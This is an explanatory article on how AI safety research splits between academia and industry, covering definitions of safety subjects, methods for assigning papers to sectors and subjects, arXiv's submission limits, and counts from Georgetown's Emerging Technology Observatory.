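# Safety research topics in academic and industry AI publications

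## What are the two sectors, and which subjects count as AI safety?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems go wrong and how to keep them from doing harm. Both universities and the companies that build these systems do this research. People often say that academia leans toward fairness, privacy and robustness, while industry leans toward interpretability, reinforcement learning from human feedback and scalable oversight. Whether that is true depends a good deal on definitions, because people disagree about which institutions belong to each sector and, much more, about which subjects count as safety.

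### Who publishes AI research

Academia means universities and public research institutes, and industry means companies, based on the affiliations listed on a paper. Academia publishes far more. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024. Of those with a known affiliation, 68.1% came from academia, 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from industry and 4.6% from nonprofits. The government share probably includes some public research institutes, so the 68.1% probably understates academia as defined here. Industry's share varies by country, at about a quarter of American AI publications and 18% of Chinese ones.

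Papers are a poor guide to who builds AI systems, though. Over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from industry, according to the United Nations University (UNU). A few companies, usually Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called frontier labs because they train the most capable models. Many other technology companies publish AI research, and Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Baidu have papers among the most cited of recent years. All of these companies count as industry, but a finding about three frontier labs may not hold for Tencent or Amazon.

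A third group of safety researchers fits neither sector. It includes nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research; fellowship programmes such as MATS, which pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors; and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The group is fairly large. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that lists safety organisations and estimates their staff, puts 50 full-time technical people at the UK institute, 31 at METR and 20 at MATS, compared with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These are rough guesses from websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected in the comments that the list misses academics who do safety work without calling it that, and that the table should show about 18 people at the centre rather than 10.

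The third group also appears in publication counts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a tracker from 2026, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. It credited each safety paper to the safety organisation that led it. MATS, a fellowship programme, had the most, with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. The rule favoured MATS, since a fellowship could get credit from a line in the acknowledgments while a company had to lead the paper. Still, a comparison with only two sectors has to drop such papers or assign them to whichever university or company the fellows list.

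### The safety subjects

Fairness research finds and reduces unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. Stanford HAI gives the example of a bank that compares its credit-scoring model's approval and error rates across demographic groups before using the model. Privacy research keeps personal data from leaking through a model or its training. If a chatbot's training text included someone's phone number, a stranger may be able to get the chatbot to reveal it.

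Robustness means keeping a model's behaviour reliable on unusual, corrupted or hostile inputs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes a driverless car that has seen stop signs of only one colour and shape. The car has in effect learned to stop at red octagons, so a stop sign that looks different could cause an accident. An example of hostile input is a user rewording a request until a chatbot gives weapons advice it should refuse.

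Robustness and fairness overlap more than their names suggest. Delaney and colleagues also illustrate robustness with face recognition systems that work less well on people of colour, who are underrepresented in the training data. For this example they cite a 2018 paper by Buolamwini and Gebru, which the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) cite in *What Is AI Safety?* as research on algorithmic bias.

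Explainability gives users or regulators understandable reasons for a model's output. For instance, a fraud-detection tool might show a merchant a plain-language reason for flagging a payment. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network computes its outputs by studying its internal parts. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues extracted internal "features" from a language model that correspond to ideas such as unsafe code and deception, and showed that turning a feature up or down changed what the model did. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, older explanation methods show roughly which parts of an input mattered most, while mechanistic interpretability looks for a fuller causal account of how the model gets from input to output. Many people call both "interpretability", which makes the sectors harder to compare, because the common description of interpretability as industry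 work refers only to the mechanistic kind.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. For example, the model drafts two replies to a complaint, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. RLHF works because judging a good answer is usually easier than writing one. That advantage disappears when tasks get hard enough, so scalable oversight research develops methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. In one proposed method, called debate, a model defends its answer against challenges from a second model, often a copy of itself, while a person judges. The person may be able to tell whether the answer withstood the challenges even if they could not have checked it alone.

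One way to test a scalable oversight method is "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert, then have the supervisor do the task as well as she can using the method and the expert grade the result. RLHF and scalable oversight are similar enough that Delaney and colleagues put them in a single category, "enhancing human feedback", although RLHF is routinely used in production and much of scalable oversight is still speculative.

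Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. An evaluator might check whether a model can help design a biological weapon or copy its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) onto another server. Many other papers test models for hate speech, stereotypes and privacy leaks. Whether those tests count as safety evaluations depends on how safety is defined.

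### A narrow meaning and a broad one

In the narrow sense used by Delaney and colleagues, AI safety means preventing large-scale accidents and misuse involving advanced systems. Their list of research approaches covers mechanistic interpretability, human feedback, robustness and dangerous-capability tests, but has no category for fairness or privacy. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a similar definition. It used a language model to sort 55,794 papers into four classes, and counts only the class for frontier systems and misalignment as safety. That class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total. Ethics and fairness form a separate class, and another covers explainability, truthfulness and reliability.

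In the broad sense, AI safety covers any work on making deployed AI behave as intended, which is roughly how the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University defines the field. This usage dates back to at least 2020, when Juric, Sandic and Brcic published *AI safety*, an early attempt to measure the field by counting publications. They searched for fairness, privacy, explainability, AI ethics and AI policy, as well as value alignment and AI systems that resist interruption.

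Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make the fullest empirical case for a broad definition of AI safety. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples and corrupted images, rather than catastrophic risks. This result partly reflects their search, which combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and so was likely to find papers on robustness. They then excluded papers that gave no safety motive, which weakens this objection but doesn't entirely remove it. They also argue that tying safety to human extinction shuts out researchers who come to it from elsewhere, gives the public a false picture, and invites resistance to safety measures from people who doubt the extinction story.

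Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They argue that this definition still excludes plenty of work, despite the worry that nearly everything would qualify. For example, it excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, and research on explaining decisions simply because people deserve an explanation, because both have other aims. This is a proposal for how the field should define safety, and they report that researchers currently often treat bias and privacy as marginal to safety or outside it.

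The narrow meaning is still useful. Delaney and colleagues wanted to tell funders which work on large-scale risks companies were not doing, and a count that included credit-scoring audits would have been little help. Either meaning is acceptable, but it is misleading to quote a percentage computed under one as if it described the other.

"Responsible AI" also overlaps with AI safety. The term covers research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, including fairness, privacy and accountability, so much of it is also safety research in the broad sense. Definitions differ on which field contains the other. Stanford HAI's framework lists safety and robustness as two dimensions of responsible AI, alongside fairness, privacy, explainability and environmental sustainability, while a broad definition of safety includes fairness. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics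 Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, instead treats safety and ethics as separate research traditions. The place of privacy is the least settled. Juric and colleagues include it in AI safety, while ETO's definition leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

### Two papers on biased hiring software

One paper shows how much it matters which subjects count as AI safety. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 language models to act as hiring managers. For each of about 6,000 real American job postings, they wrote four pairs of candidate profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model answered yes or no to whether it would offer each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, and any difference between the two groups in the rate of yes answers had to come from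 the names.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, compared with the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large American firms. Every model released in 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. The reversal depends on a single older model, so the results are better evidence about current systems than about a trend. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how companies train models after the initial phase explain the reversal, but they did not test this.

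All three authors work in the finance department of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, so the paper belongs to academia. Its subject is fairness, which counts as AI safety under the broad meaning but not the narrow one. The paper fits the broad meaning because it measures an unintended harm in a way employers already use AI. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination. The paper falls outside the narrow meaning because nothing in it concerns a large-scale accident or misuse. Academia produces a great many fairness papers, so the choice of meaning can change the totals used to compare the sectors.

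Other papers are harder to place. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) also studies hiring. Karvonen and Marks found that instructions against bias, which work in simple tests, fail once the prompt contains realistic details such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12%, again in favour of Black and female candidates.

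Their remedy adjusts the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations for each of two groups and took the difference between the averages as a "race direction" or a "gender direction". Then, while the model processed a résumé, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups. The bias fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%.

The paper's goal is fairness and its method is interpretability, so a classifier that allows one label per paper would record only one of them. Its sector is also hard to assign, because Karvonen, the first author, is independent and Marks works at Anthropic. The paper belongs to neither sector if only the first author counts, but if any listed affiliation counts, it is an industry paper on a subject usually credited to academia.

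### Three questions in one description

Saying that a subject "belongs" to academia or industry can mean that the sector started it, publishes most of the papers on it, or gives it a larger share of its own work than the other sector does. People easily confuse these meanings, and the same subject can belong to different sectors depending on which one is used.

A few early papers establish which sector started a subject, but not which sector later published more on it. For example, a company can introduce a method that hundreds of universities then take up. The number of papers a sector publishes on a subject mostly reflects the sector's size. In the AI Index, about 681 of every 1,000 AI papers come from academia and 115 from industry. If academia devoted 1% of its papers to a subject and industry devoted 3%, academia would publish about seven papers on it and industry about three, even though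 industry would be three times as specialised in the subject.

That last figure is a specialisation ratio, which is a subject's share of one sector's papers divided by its share of the other's. The common description is a claim about this ratio because it concerns what each sector leans toward, though people often defend it with raw counts or with stories about who came first. Raw counts are an especially poor test because academia publishes far more papers. At the AI Index's proportions, industry would have to give a subject about six times the share that academia gives it before the two published equal numbers of papers on it.

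## How is a paper assigned to a sector and a subject?

To calculate a specialisation ratio, researchers must first decide which sector each paper came from and what it is about. They choose a source of papers, read the authors' affiliations, divide the credit when both sectors took part, and label the subject. Each step involves judgment, so two careful teams can get different shares from much the same literature.

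### Choosing a source

Large studies often start from a bibliographic database, which holds the titles, abstracts, authors and affiliations of millions of papers. Elsevier's Scopus concentrates on peer-reviewed work. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) used about 6 million Scopus papers from 2010 to 2022. Peer review sets a minimum standard, but relying on it leaves out research that a company publishes only on its own website.

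OpenAlex is a free database that grew out of the Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft has discontinued. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) preferred the Microsoft database to Scopus because it held more conference papers, and AI researchers often publish at conferences rather than in journals.

OpenAlex still has gaps, including in its coverage of frontier labs. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) searched it for generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities and found nothing from Anthropic. The study added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so its count for Meta is probably too low. Even with these additions, the data seem to lack one of the best-known papers on RLHF, published in 2022 by Ouyang and colleagues at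 OpenAI and cited about 13,000 times. They contain only an earlier version with no citations. This omission barely affects a count of papers but would greatly affect a count of citations.

Conference proceedings avoid some of these problems because the organisers post every accepted paper. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, downloaded all 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, for 2010 to 2023. They did so because the databases left out some of these papers or recorded them inaccurately. However, two conferences may not represent the whole field.

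arXiv is the largest preprint server, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. It is fast, and both sectors use it heavily. However, it keeps no curated record of affiliations, so anyone who counts arXiv papers by sector has to find the affiliations elsewhere. Färber and Tampakis describe how Klinger and colleagues did this in 2020 for about 90,000 AI preprints, by matching the titles to the Microsoft database and then looking up the authors' institutions in a public register.

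Work that companies never publish is missing from all of these sources.

### Reading the affiliations

Authors write the same affiliation in different ways. One Berkeley researcher writes "EECS Department" and another writes "Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences Department", and a computer treats these as different places until someone corrects it. Yamauchi and Katsurai used one program to extract the affiliations from each PDF and another to match them to the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions. The second program matched 22,408 of the 25,581 distinct affiliation strings to 2,648 institutions.

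For the names that didn't match, they combined three automatic methods: lists and keywords, the web domains that a Google search returned, and a trained classifier. On its own, the keyword method would get many research institutes wrong, because it treats a name as academic if it contains a fragment such as "Universi" or "School" and as a company otherwise. Four people looked up the 1,842 institutions on which the three methods disagreed, which took about 35 hours.

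The registry sorts institutions into eight types, including education, company, nonprofit, government and healthcare. Yamauchi and Katsurai counted only companies as industry and everything else as academia. Färber and Tampakis used an older register with the same eight types, but included only educational institutions and companies in their comparison. A paper from a safety nonprofit or a government institute therefore counts as academic under the first rule and belongs to neither sector under the second. Nonprofits and government institutes do a lot of AI safety research, so the choice of rule matters here, though it would hardly matter in most of computer science.

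Other studies define the sectors more narrowly. Ahmed and colleagues define industry as firms that own at least one AI patent and academia as 100 leading American universities, which leaves out start-ups without AI patents and universities such as Tsinghua. Strauss and colleagues cover eleven named institutions, including Google DeepMind and Stanford, so their results describe those institutions rather than companies and universities in general.

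Authors with two affiliations are harder to classify. Strauss and colleagues assign each author to one institution. If an author lists one of the eleven institutions, they use that one, and otherwise they use the first affiliation listed. This favours the eleven over other institutions, and it doesn't determine which one to use for a professor who lists two of them, such as Stanford and Google DeepMind.

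### Dividing the credit

Suppose ten people write a paper together, two at a company and eight at universities. There are four common ways to credit it.

Whole counting credits a paper with both academic and industry authors to each sector as one full paper. This is a sensible way to count the papers a sector took part in, but the two totals add up to more than the number of papers.

Fractional counting divides the paper by authors:

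credit to a sector = number of authors from that sector ÷ number of all authors on the paper

If a paper has two industry authors and eight academic authors, industry gets 0.2 of the paper and academia gets 0.8. A sector's total is the sum of these fractions over all papers. Strauss and colleagues use this rule for most of their results. The rule gives every author equal weight, so a company that supplied the model, the computing power and two of the ten authors still gets only 0.2.

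First-author counting assigns the whole paper to the sector of its first author, who in computer science has usually done most of the work. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that most papers with authors from both sectors have an academic first author, so this rule tends to favour academia.

Single-sector counting keeps only papers whose authors all come from one sector. It gives a clean contrast between academia and industry, but it drops the example paper. At AAAI and IJCAI, it would drop 1,919 papers, or about 9%. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba each contributed to more than 500 of those, so the rule would remove a good part of what some companies publish.

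| Counting rule | Credit to academia | Credit to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| First-author, university researcher first | 1 | 0 |
| First-author, company researcher first | 0 | 1 |
| Single-sector | 0 | 0 |

According to Färber and Tampakis, Klinger and colleagues instead split papers by whether any company took part. If every paper with company participation counts as industry, the example paper is an industry paper despite its eight university authors.

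The choice of counting method matters more when mixed papers are common. Suppose a subject has ten purely academic papers, ten purely company papers and ten mixed papers like the example, each with a university researcher as first author. Industry's share is 50% under whole or single-sector counting, 40% under fractional counting and 33% under first-author counting.

The real data of Strauss and colleagues show a similar effect. Whole counting gives 795 academic and 383 corporate papers on safety and reliability, a ratio of about 2.1. Fractional counting gives 438 and 255, a ratio of about 1.7. Much of the credit lost under fractional counting goes to co-authors at institutions outside the eleven, and the universities evidently share more of their papers with such co-authors than the companies do.

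### arXiv's categories

Every arXiv paper already has a subject category. The main categories for AI research include cs.LG for machine learning, cs.CL for language, cs.CV for computer vision, cs.CY for computers and society, and cs.CR for cryptography and security. However, authors can list a paper in more than one category, and arXiv's moderators may move it.

None of these categories is specific to safety. They follow the technical divisions of computer science, and safety research falls under several of them. arXiv's description of cs.LG includes robustness, explanation and fairness, but only as parts of general machine learning research, so counting cs.LG papers gives almost no information about how many concern fairness. A paper on RLHF could reasonably go in cs.LG or cs.CL. One on corrupting the training data of a malware detector would suit cs.CR, alongside papers on encryption. Ahmed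 and colleagues' own study of responsible AI is in cs.CY.

The name of cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence, is especially misleading. arXiv's description, which the open-source software group rOpenSci reproduces, excludes vision, robotics, machine learning and language because each has its own category. The remaining topics include planning, theorem proving and knowledge representation. Many authors also list machine learning papers under cs.AI, but treating the category as all of AI would still produce an unrepresentative selection of papers.

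A researcher studying safety on arXiv therefore has to define each safety subject, apply the definitions to every title and abstract, and check a sample by hand to see how often the labels are wrong. The researcher must also count a paper only once if it appears in two categories.

### Keywords, classifiers and language models

The simplest way to apply a definition is to search for keywords. Strauss and colleagues first kept every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a list. The list included "fairness", "robustness" and "alignment", but also "control", "testing" and "evaluation", which are common across machine learning papers. About half of the papers passed. They then used a language model from OpenAI to check whether each of these papers concerned safety and reliability. This removed about two-thirds of them, so keywords alone would have given a count roughly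 three times as large.

Keywords can also miss papers. The list did not include "jailbreak", "hallucination" or "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). A paper on one of these subjects reached the language model in the second stage only if its title or abstract contained a listed word.

A trained classifier instead learns from a sample of papers that people have labeled by hand. It learns which patterns of words go with each label, then labels the remaining papers. It can catch papers that use unexpected vocabulary, but it also reproduces any mistakes in the original sample. Ahmed and colleagues used a trained classifier, a list of keywords suggested by experts, and Google's language model Gemini. These methods tend to go wrong in different ways, so a result that holds under all three is more believable than one based on a single method.

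Researchers who use a language model to classify papers can write their definitions in ordinary prose. Strauss and colleagues gave the model descriptions of eight safety subjects and had it read each paper's title and abstract, choose one subject, and justify the choice. Researchers can easily change a definition and run the process again, but the results depend on how they word the definitions. An abstract may also mention safety only to make the work sound more important.

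### How labels mislead

Some errors come from words with several meanings. In wireless networking, "fairness" usually means sharing bandwidth evenly among devices. Many networking papers now use machine learning, so a search for "fairness" together with AI terms will pick them up. "Alignment" can mean matching a sentence to its translation or an image to its caption. Strauss and colleagues' search for generative AI papers used the word "transformer", which can mean the neural network design behind most language models or a piece of electrical equipment.

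Such errors don't necessarily cancel out. If universities write most of the networking papers, for instance, a keyword count will overstate academia's interest in algorithmic fairness, which is what people use these counts to measure.

Giving each paper only one label loses information about work such as Karvonen and Marks's hiring paper, which concerns both fairness and interpretability. Strauss and colleagues also split robustness between two categories, with robustness to minor changes under "testing and evaluation" and robustness to hostile inputs under "privacy and security". Readers therefore can't use these categories to count robustness papers or to separate privacy from security, although the common description of academia names both robustness and privacy. The category for risks after release was meant to include sycophancy and persuasion, but several papers on these subjects were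 placed under alignment and other categories, so Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search to find them.

"Interpretability" is probably the most troublesome label. Strauss and colleagues use a single category for interpretability and transparency, which covers both explainability and mechanistic work. If academic papers are mostly about explainability and industry papers mostly about mechanisms, the combined category could show no difference between the sectors. It therefore can't be used to test whether industry leans toward mechanistic interpretability.

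Their alignment category has a similar problem. It covers deception and power-seeking, but also work that makes a model "functional, helpful, and harmless", so it could include RLHF, scalable oversight and a fair amount of ordinary product improvement.

### Working out a specialisation ratio

Once each paper has a sector and a subject, the ratio is simple arithmetic. With industry on top, it is:

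specialisation ratio = (industry papers on the subject ÷ all industry papers) ÷ (academic papers on the subject ÷ all academic papers)

A ratio of 1 means the subject makes up the same share of papers in both sectors. A ratio above 1 means its share is larger in industry, and a ratio below 1 means it is larger in academia.

Strauss and colleagues, for example, used fractional counting to arrive at 3,578 academic and 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI. They searched these for terms about accuracy, such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors, and found 28 academic and 24 corporate papers.

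- Academic share: 28 ÷ 3,578 = 0.78%
- Corporate share: 24 ÷ 1,527 = 1.57%
- Specialisation ratio: 1.57 ÷ 0.78 = about 2.0

Academia published more papers on accuracy, but the subject took up about twice as large a share of the companies' research.

The study's appendix gives 3,140 academic and 1,272 corporate papers for "all generative AI", compared with 3,578 and 1,527 above. The smaller totals apparently leave out the safety papers, since the differences are exactly the 438 academic and 255 corporate safety papers.

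Accuracy papers can also be counted as a share of each sector's safety papers. Dividing by 438 and 255 instead gives a ratio of about 1.5, which is lower because these companies devote more of their papers to safety. This ratio is rough, since the language model classed only 55% of the accuracy papers as safety and reliability research. "Industry leans toward accuracy" can mean a larger share of all its AI papers or of its safety papers, so a study should specify which.

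The counts are also small. If we treat them as a random sample, the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 1.2 to 3.5. Accuracy probably does lean toward these five companies, but the factor of two is only a rough estimate.

### arXiv's submission limit and later counts

arXiv, the source of these shares, has changed a good deal, and any comparison over time has to account for that. Since 1 October 2026, it has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month across all categories and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026) announced the limit on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, as a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI. Submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, points out that cs.AI submissions grew more than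 sixfold from 2024 to 2026.

Part of this growth probably doesn't reflect more research. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, reports that arXiv has complained about "thin papers of narrow scope" and "salami papers", which researchers produce by splitting one study into several articles. If AI tools make splitting easier, the number of papers on a subject can double with little additional work behind them.

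The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to co-authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. Rejected papers count toward the limit, according to Avasthi. arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the limit's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

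Even so, counts from before and after October 2026 are not strictly comparable. The limit most affects people who submit many papers alone, while a large team at a company or a university can spread its papers among its members. It is unclear which sector will lose more papers from its count. If the limit affects both sectors and all subjects about equally, it will distort raw totals but leave specialisation ratios roughly unchanged.

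Earlier rule changes may have affected subjects and sectors less evenly. In late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the change did not affect ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology. But position papers are probably more common in AI policy and ethics than in robustness research, so policy and ethics may appear to shrink in arXiv counts from 2026. Gault reports that in January 2026 arXiv began requiring all new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where previously an academic email address had been enough. This mainly affects new authors at universities.

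arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions* explains that arXiv numbers a paper by the month of its announcement, which can be later than the month of submission. A paper submitted in late December may therefore count toward January. Monthly counts are less reliable than they used to be because moderators now take days or weeks over some papers. Conference proceedings offer a partial check on these problems, since arXiv's rules don't decide which papers a conference accepts.

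## What do the Emerging Technology Observatory's data show?

ETO's *Research Almanac*, a free online dashboard on English-language research into AI and other new technologies, has one of the largest counts of AI safety research. ETO is a project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Almanac lists the countries, universities and companies that publish the most AI safety articles, and how often other researchers cite those articles. Its tables don't divide each sector's articles by safety subject, so they can't be used to calculate a subject's specialisation ratio. For example, they show how much safety research Google or Stanford publishes, but not how much of it concerns robustness or fairness.

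### What the Almanac counts

The Almanac's articles come from the Merged Academic Corpus, a private database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources: OpenAlex, arXiv, Semantic Scholar, The Lens and Papers with Code. Software merges duplicate records, such as two with the same title and author surnames, so a preprint and its later conference version should normally count as one article.

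The safety count covers only articles with an English title or abstract. This probably lowers the figures for Chinese institutions such as Tencent and Tsinghua University, since some of their work appears only in Chinese. Research that a company posts only on its own website may be missing too.

ETO's broad definition of safety covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment with human values, along with less obvious subjects such as user training and AI systems that coordinate well with people. Safety has to be an article's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. Work on building a particular idea of fairness into a system would normally count, but work on what fairness means would not. ETO also leaves out most policy research. These exclusions probably remove more university work than company work.

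The definition leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, so the safety count can't be used to test whether academia leans toward privacy. In 2026, ETO added separate Almanac pages on adversarial machine learning and on AI and information privacy, which are more narrowly focused than the safety page.

### How the classifier works

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and used a detailed written definition to mark each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently applied the definition to 256 of these articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

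Since 2,806 articles are a small sample for training a classifier, ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and labelled them automatically. It used 83 simple rules, each of which votes on whether an article concerns safety. Of these, 69 rely on keywords, other text patterns or publication dates, and 14 rely on groups of articles with similar wording. ETO combined the votes into provisional labels, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

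When tested against the staff's own labels, the classifier correctly identified 79.8% of the real safety articles (its recall), and 73.1% of the articles it labelled as safety were correct (its precision). At these rates, in a collection with 1,000 real safety articles, it would label 798 of them, miss 202, and wrongly label about 294 others. The total of about 1,092 is close to the true count because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but more than a quarter of the labelled articles would not be about safety.

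The real error rate may be higher than the one ETO measured, because ETO drew some of its test articles from conferences and workshops related to safety, and safety articles are much rarer in AI research as a whole. Even if the classifier mislabels the same fraction of non-safety articles, a larger proportion of its safety labels will be false when safety articles are rarer. This matters less for comparing institutions if the false labels are spread evenly among them, but ETO does not report error rates by institution or sector.

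### The leading universities and companies

Eight of the ten organisations with the most safety articles from 2019 to 2024 are academic. The table shows ETO figures for these eight and the ten leading companies.

| Organisation | Safety articles | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| **Academia** | | |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 |
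| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53.0 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 |
| **Industry** | | |
| Google (probably) | 363 | 199.5 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |
| IBM | 241 | 45.0 |
| Amazon | 194 | 59.0 |
| Tencent | 162 | 73.6 |
| Alibaba | 125 | 77.9 |
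| Meta | 124 | 70.5 |
| Robert Bosch | 93 | 59.6 |
| Nvidia | 83 | 61.2 |
| Baidu | 76 | 63.1 |

The leading company's name is missing from a stored copy of ETO's table, but it is almost certainly Google. The unnamed company is American and published more safety articles than Microsoft, and IBM, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia are listed separately. Google also ranked first among all organisations in the previous edition.

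Google's safety articles average 199.5 citations each, more than twice Carnegie Mellon's average, but about 89% of Google's citations went to 119 articles that ETO places among the most-cited 10% for their year. Those 119 articles average 540 citations each, and the other 244 average about 33. Carnegie Mellon's articles outside its own most-cited group average about 24.

Google also accounts for most of industry's apparent lead in citations. The ten companies average about 97 citations per article, compared with about 66 for the eight academic institutions. Without Google, the companies' average falls to about 71.

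### How much of the research comes from companies?

The ten companies' counts add up to 1,787. The Almanac includes about 56,000 safety articles in total, since the 11,829 with an American author make up 21% of them. The ten companies therefore contributed to at most about 3.2% of the articles, as far as ETO could identify their authors.

This is an upper limit because the sum includes some articles more than once. ETO uses whole counting, so an article by researchers at Google and Microsoft adds two to the companies' sum. The number of different articles is probably below 1,787.

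It is only a rough ceiling, because other problems make the companies' counts too low. ETO doesn't link parts of an organisation to their parent, so an article whose author lists "Google Cloud Services" as an affiliation may not count toward Google. Articles with missing author affiliations count toward the total of 56,000 but not toward any company's count.

The 3.2% figure covers only the top ten companies, so it is not an estimate for industry as a whole. Safety research is spread over many institutions, and even the eight leading academic ones have a combined count of only 3,735, or 6.7% of the total. The AI Index's figure of 11.5% for industry's share of AI publications covers all companies and only publications with a known affiliation, so comparing it with 3.2% would make industry look much less interested in safety than it may be.

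A company's rank also depends heavily on how much AI research it publishes. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker*, retired in March 2026, counted all AI articles by companies, including 11,213 from Alphabet, Google's parent, 10,706 from Microsoft, 7,978 from IBM and 4,915 from Tencent. Each of these companies' safety count in the Almanac is about 3% of its figure in the tracker. The two tools cover different years, so the exact percentage means little, but the similarity suggests that these companies rank highly mostly because they publish so much AI research. Huawei seems to be an exception, since it has 4,892 AI articles in the tracker but isn't in the safety top ten.

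### Why are OpenAI and Anthropic missing?

OpenAI's small output also explains much of its absence from the top ten. ETO's *OpenAI*, a profile from the same tracker, counts 166 AI articles of all kinds from the company between 2015 and 2025, which ranked it 70th among the companies tracked. Baidu is tenth in the Almanac with 76 safety articles. To match that, OpenAI would have had to publish 76 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, nearly half of its AI articles from 2015 to 2025.

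Anthropic, founded only in 2021, is also a small publisher by these standards. Its research may be especially hard to count. Strauss and colleagues found none of its generative AI papers when they searched OpenAlex, one of the corpus's five sources.

Both labs also publish preprints, and author affiliations for preprints have been hard to obtain in bulk. *Project Results From COMET* (Price, 2026) reports that the COMET project trained a small language model to extract affiliations from arXiv papers, producing the first open affiliation data for all of arXiv up to December 2025. Before that, a count of papers could include a lab's preprint without crediting it to the lab.

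### Comparing the editions

ETO has published figures on AI safety research for three overlapping periods. *The state of global AI safety research* gives the oldest figures, and *Still a drop in the bucket*, published in April 2025, gives the next oldest.

| Period | Safety articles | Share with American authors | Share with Chinese authors | American share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
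| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% |

If the table is read as a trend, American safety research is losing ground very quickly. Google also seems to have declined, from first place among all organisations in the 2018–2023 edition to seventh in the next.

Most of this change is probably not real. The last two editions each cover six years, and the only difference is that the later one replaces 2018 with 2024. The American share in the earlier edition implies about 13,500 articles, compared with 11,829 in the later one. Yet the later edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the swap should have raised the American count. Google's fall is just as hard to explain, because Carnegie Mellon used to be behind Google and is now 283 articles ahead.

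A more likely explanation is that ETO changed how it identifies authors' institutions. In October 2025 it updated the model that matches affiliations to organisations. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the latest edition uses "more accurate author-affiliation metadata". If that is the reason, some of the earlier figures may have been too high.

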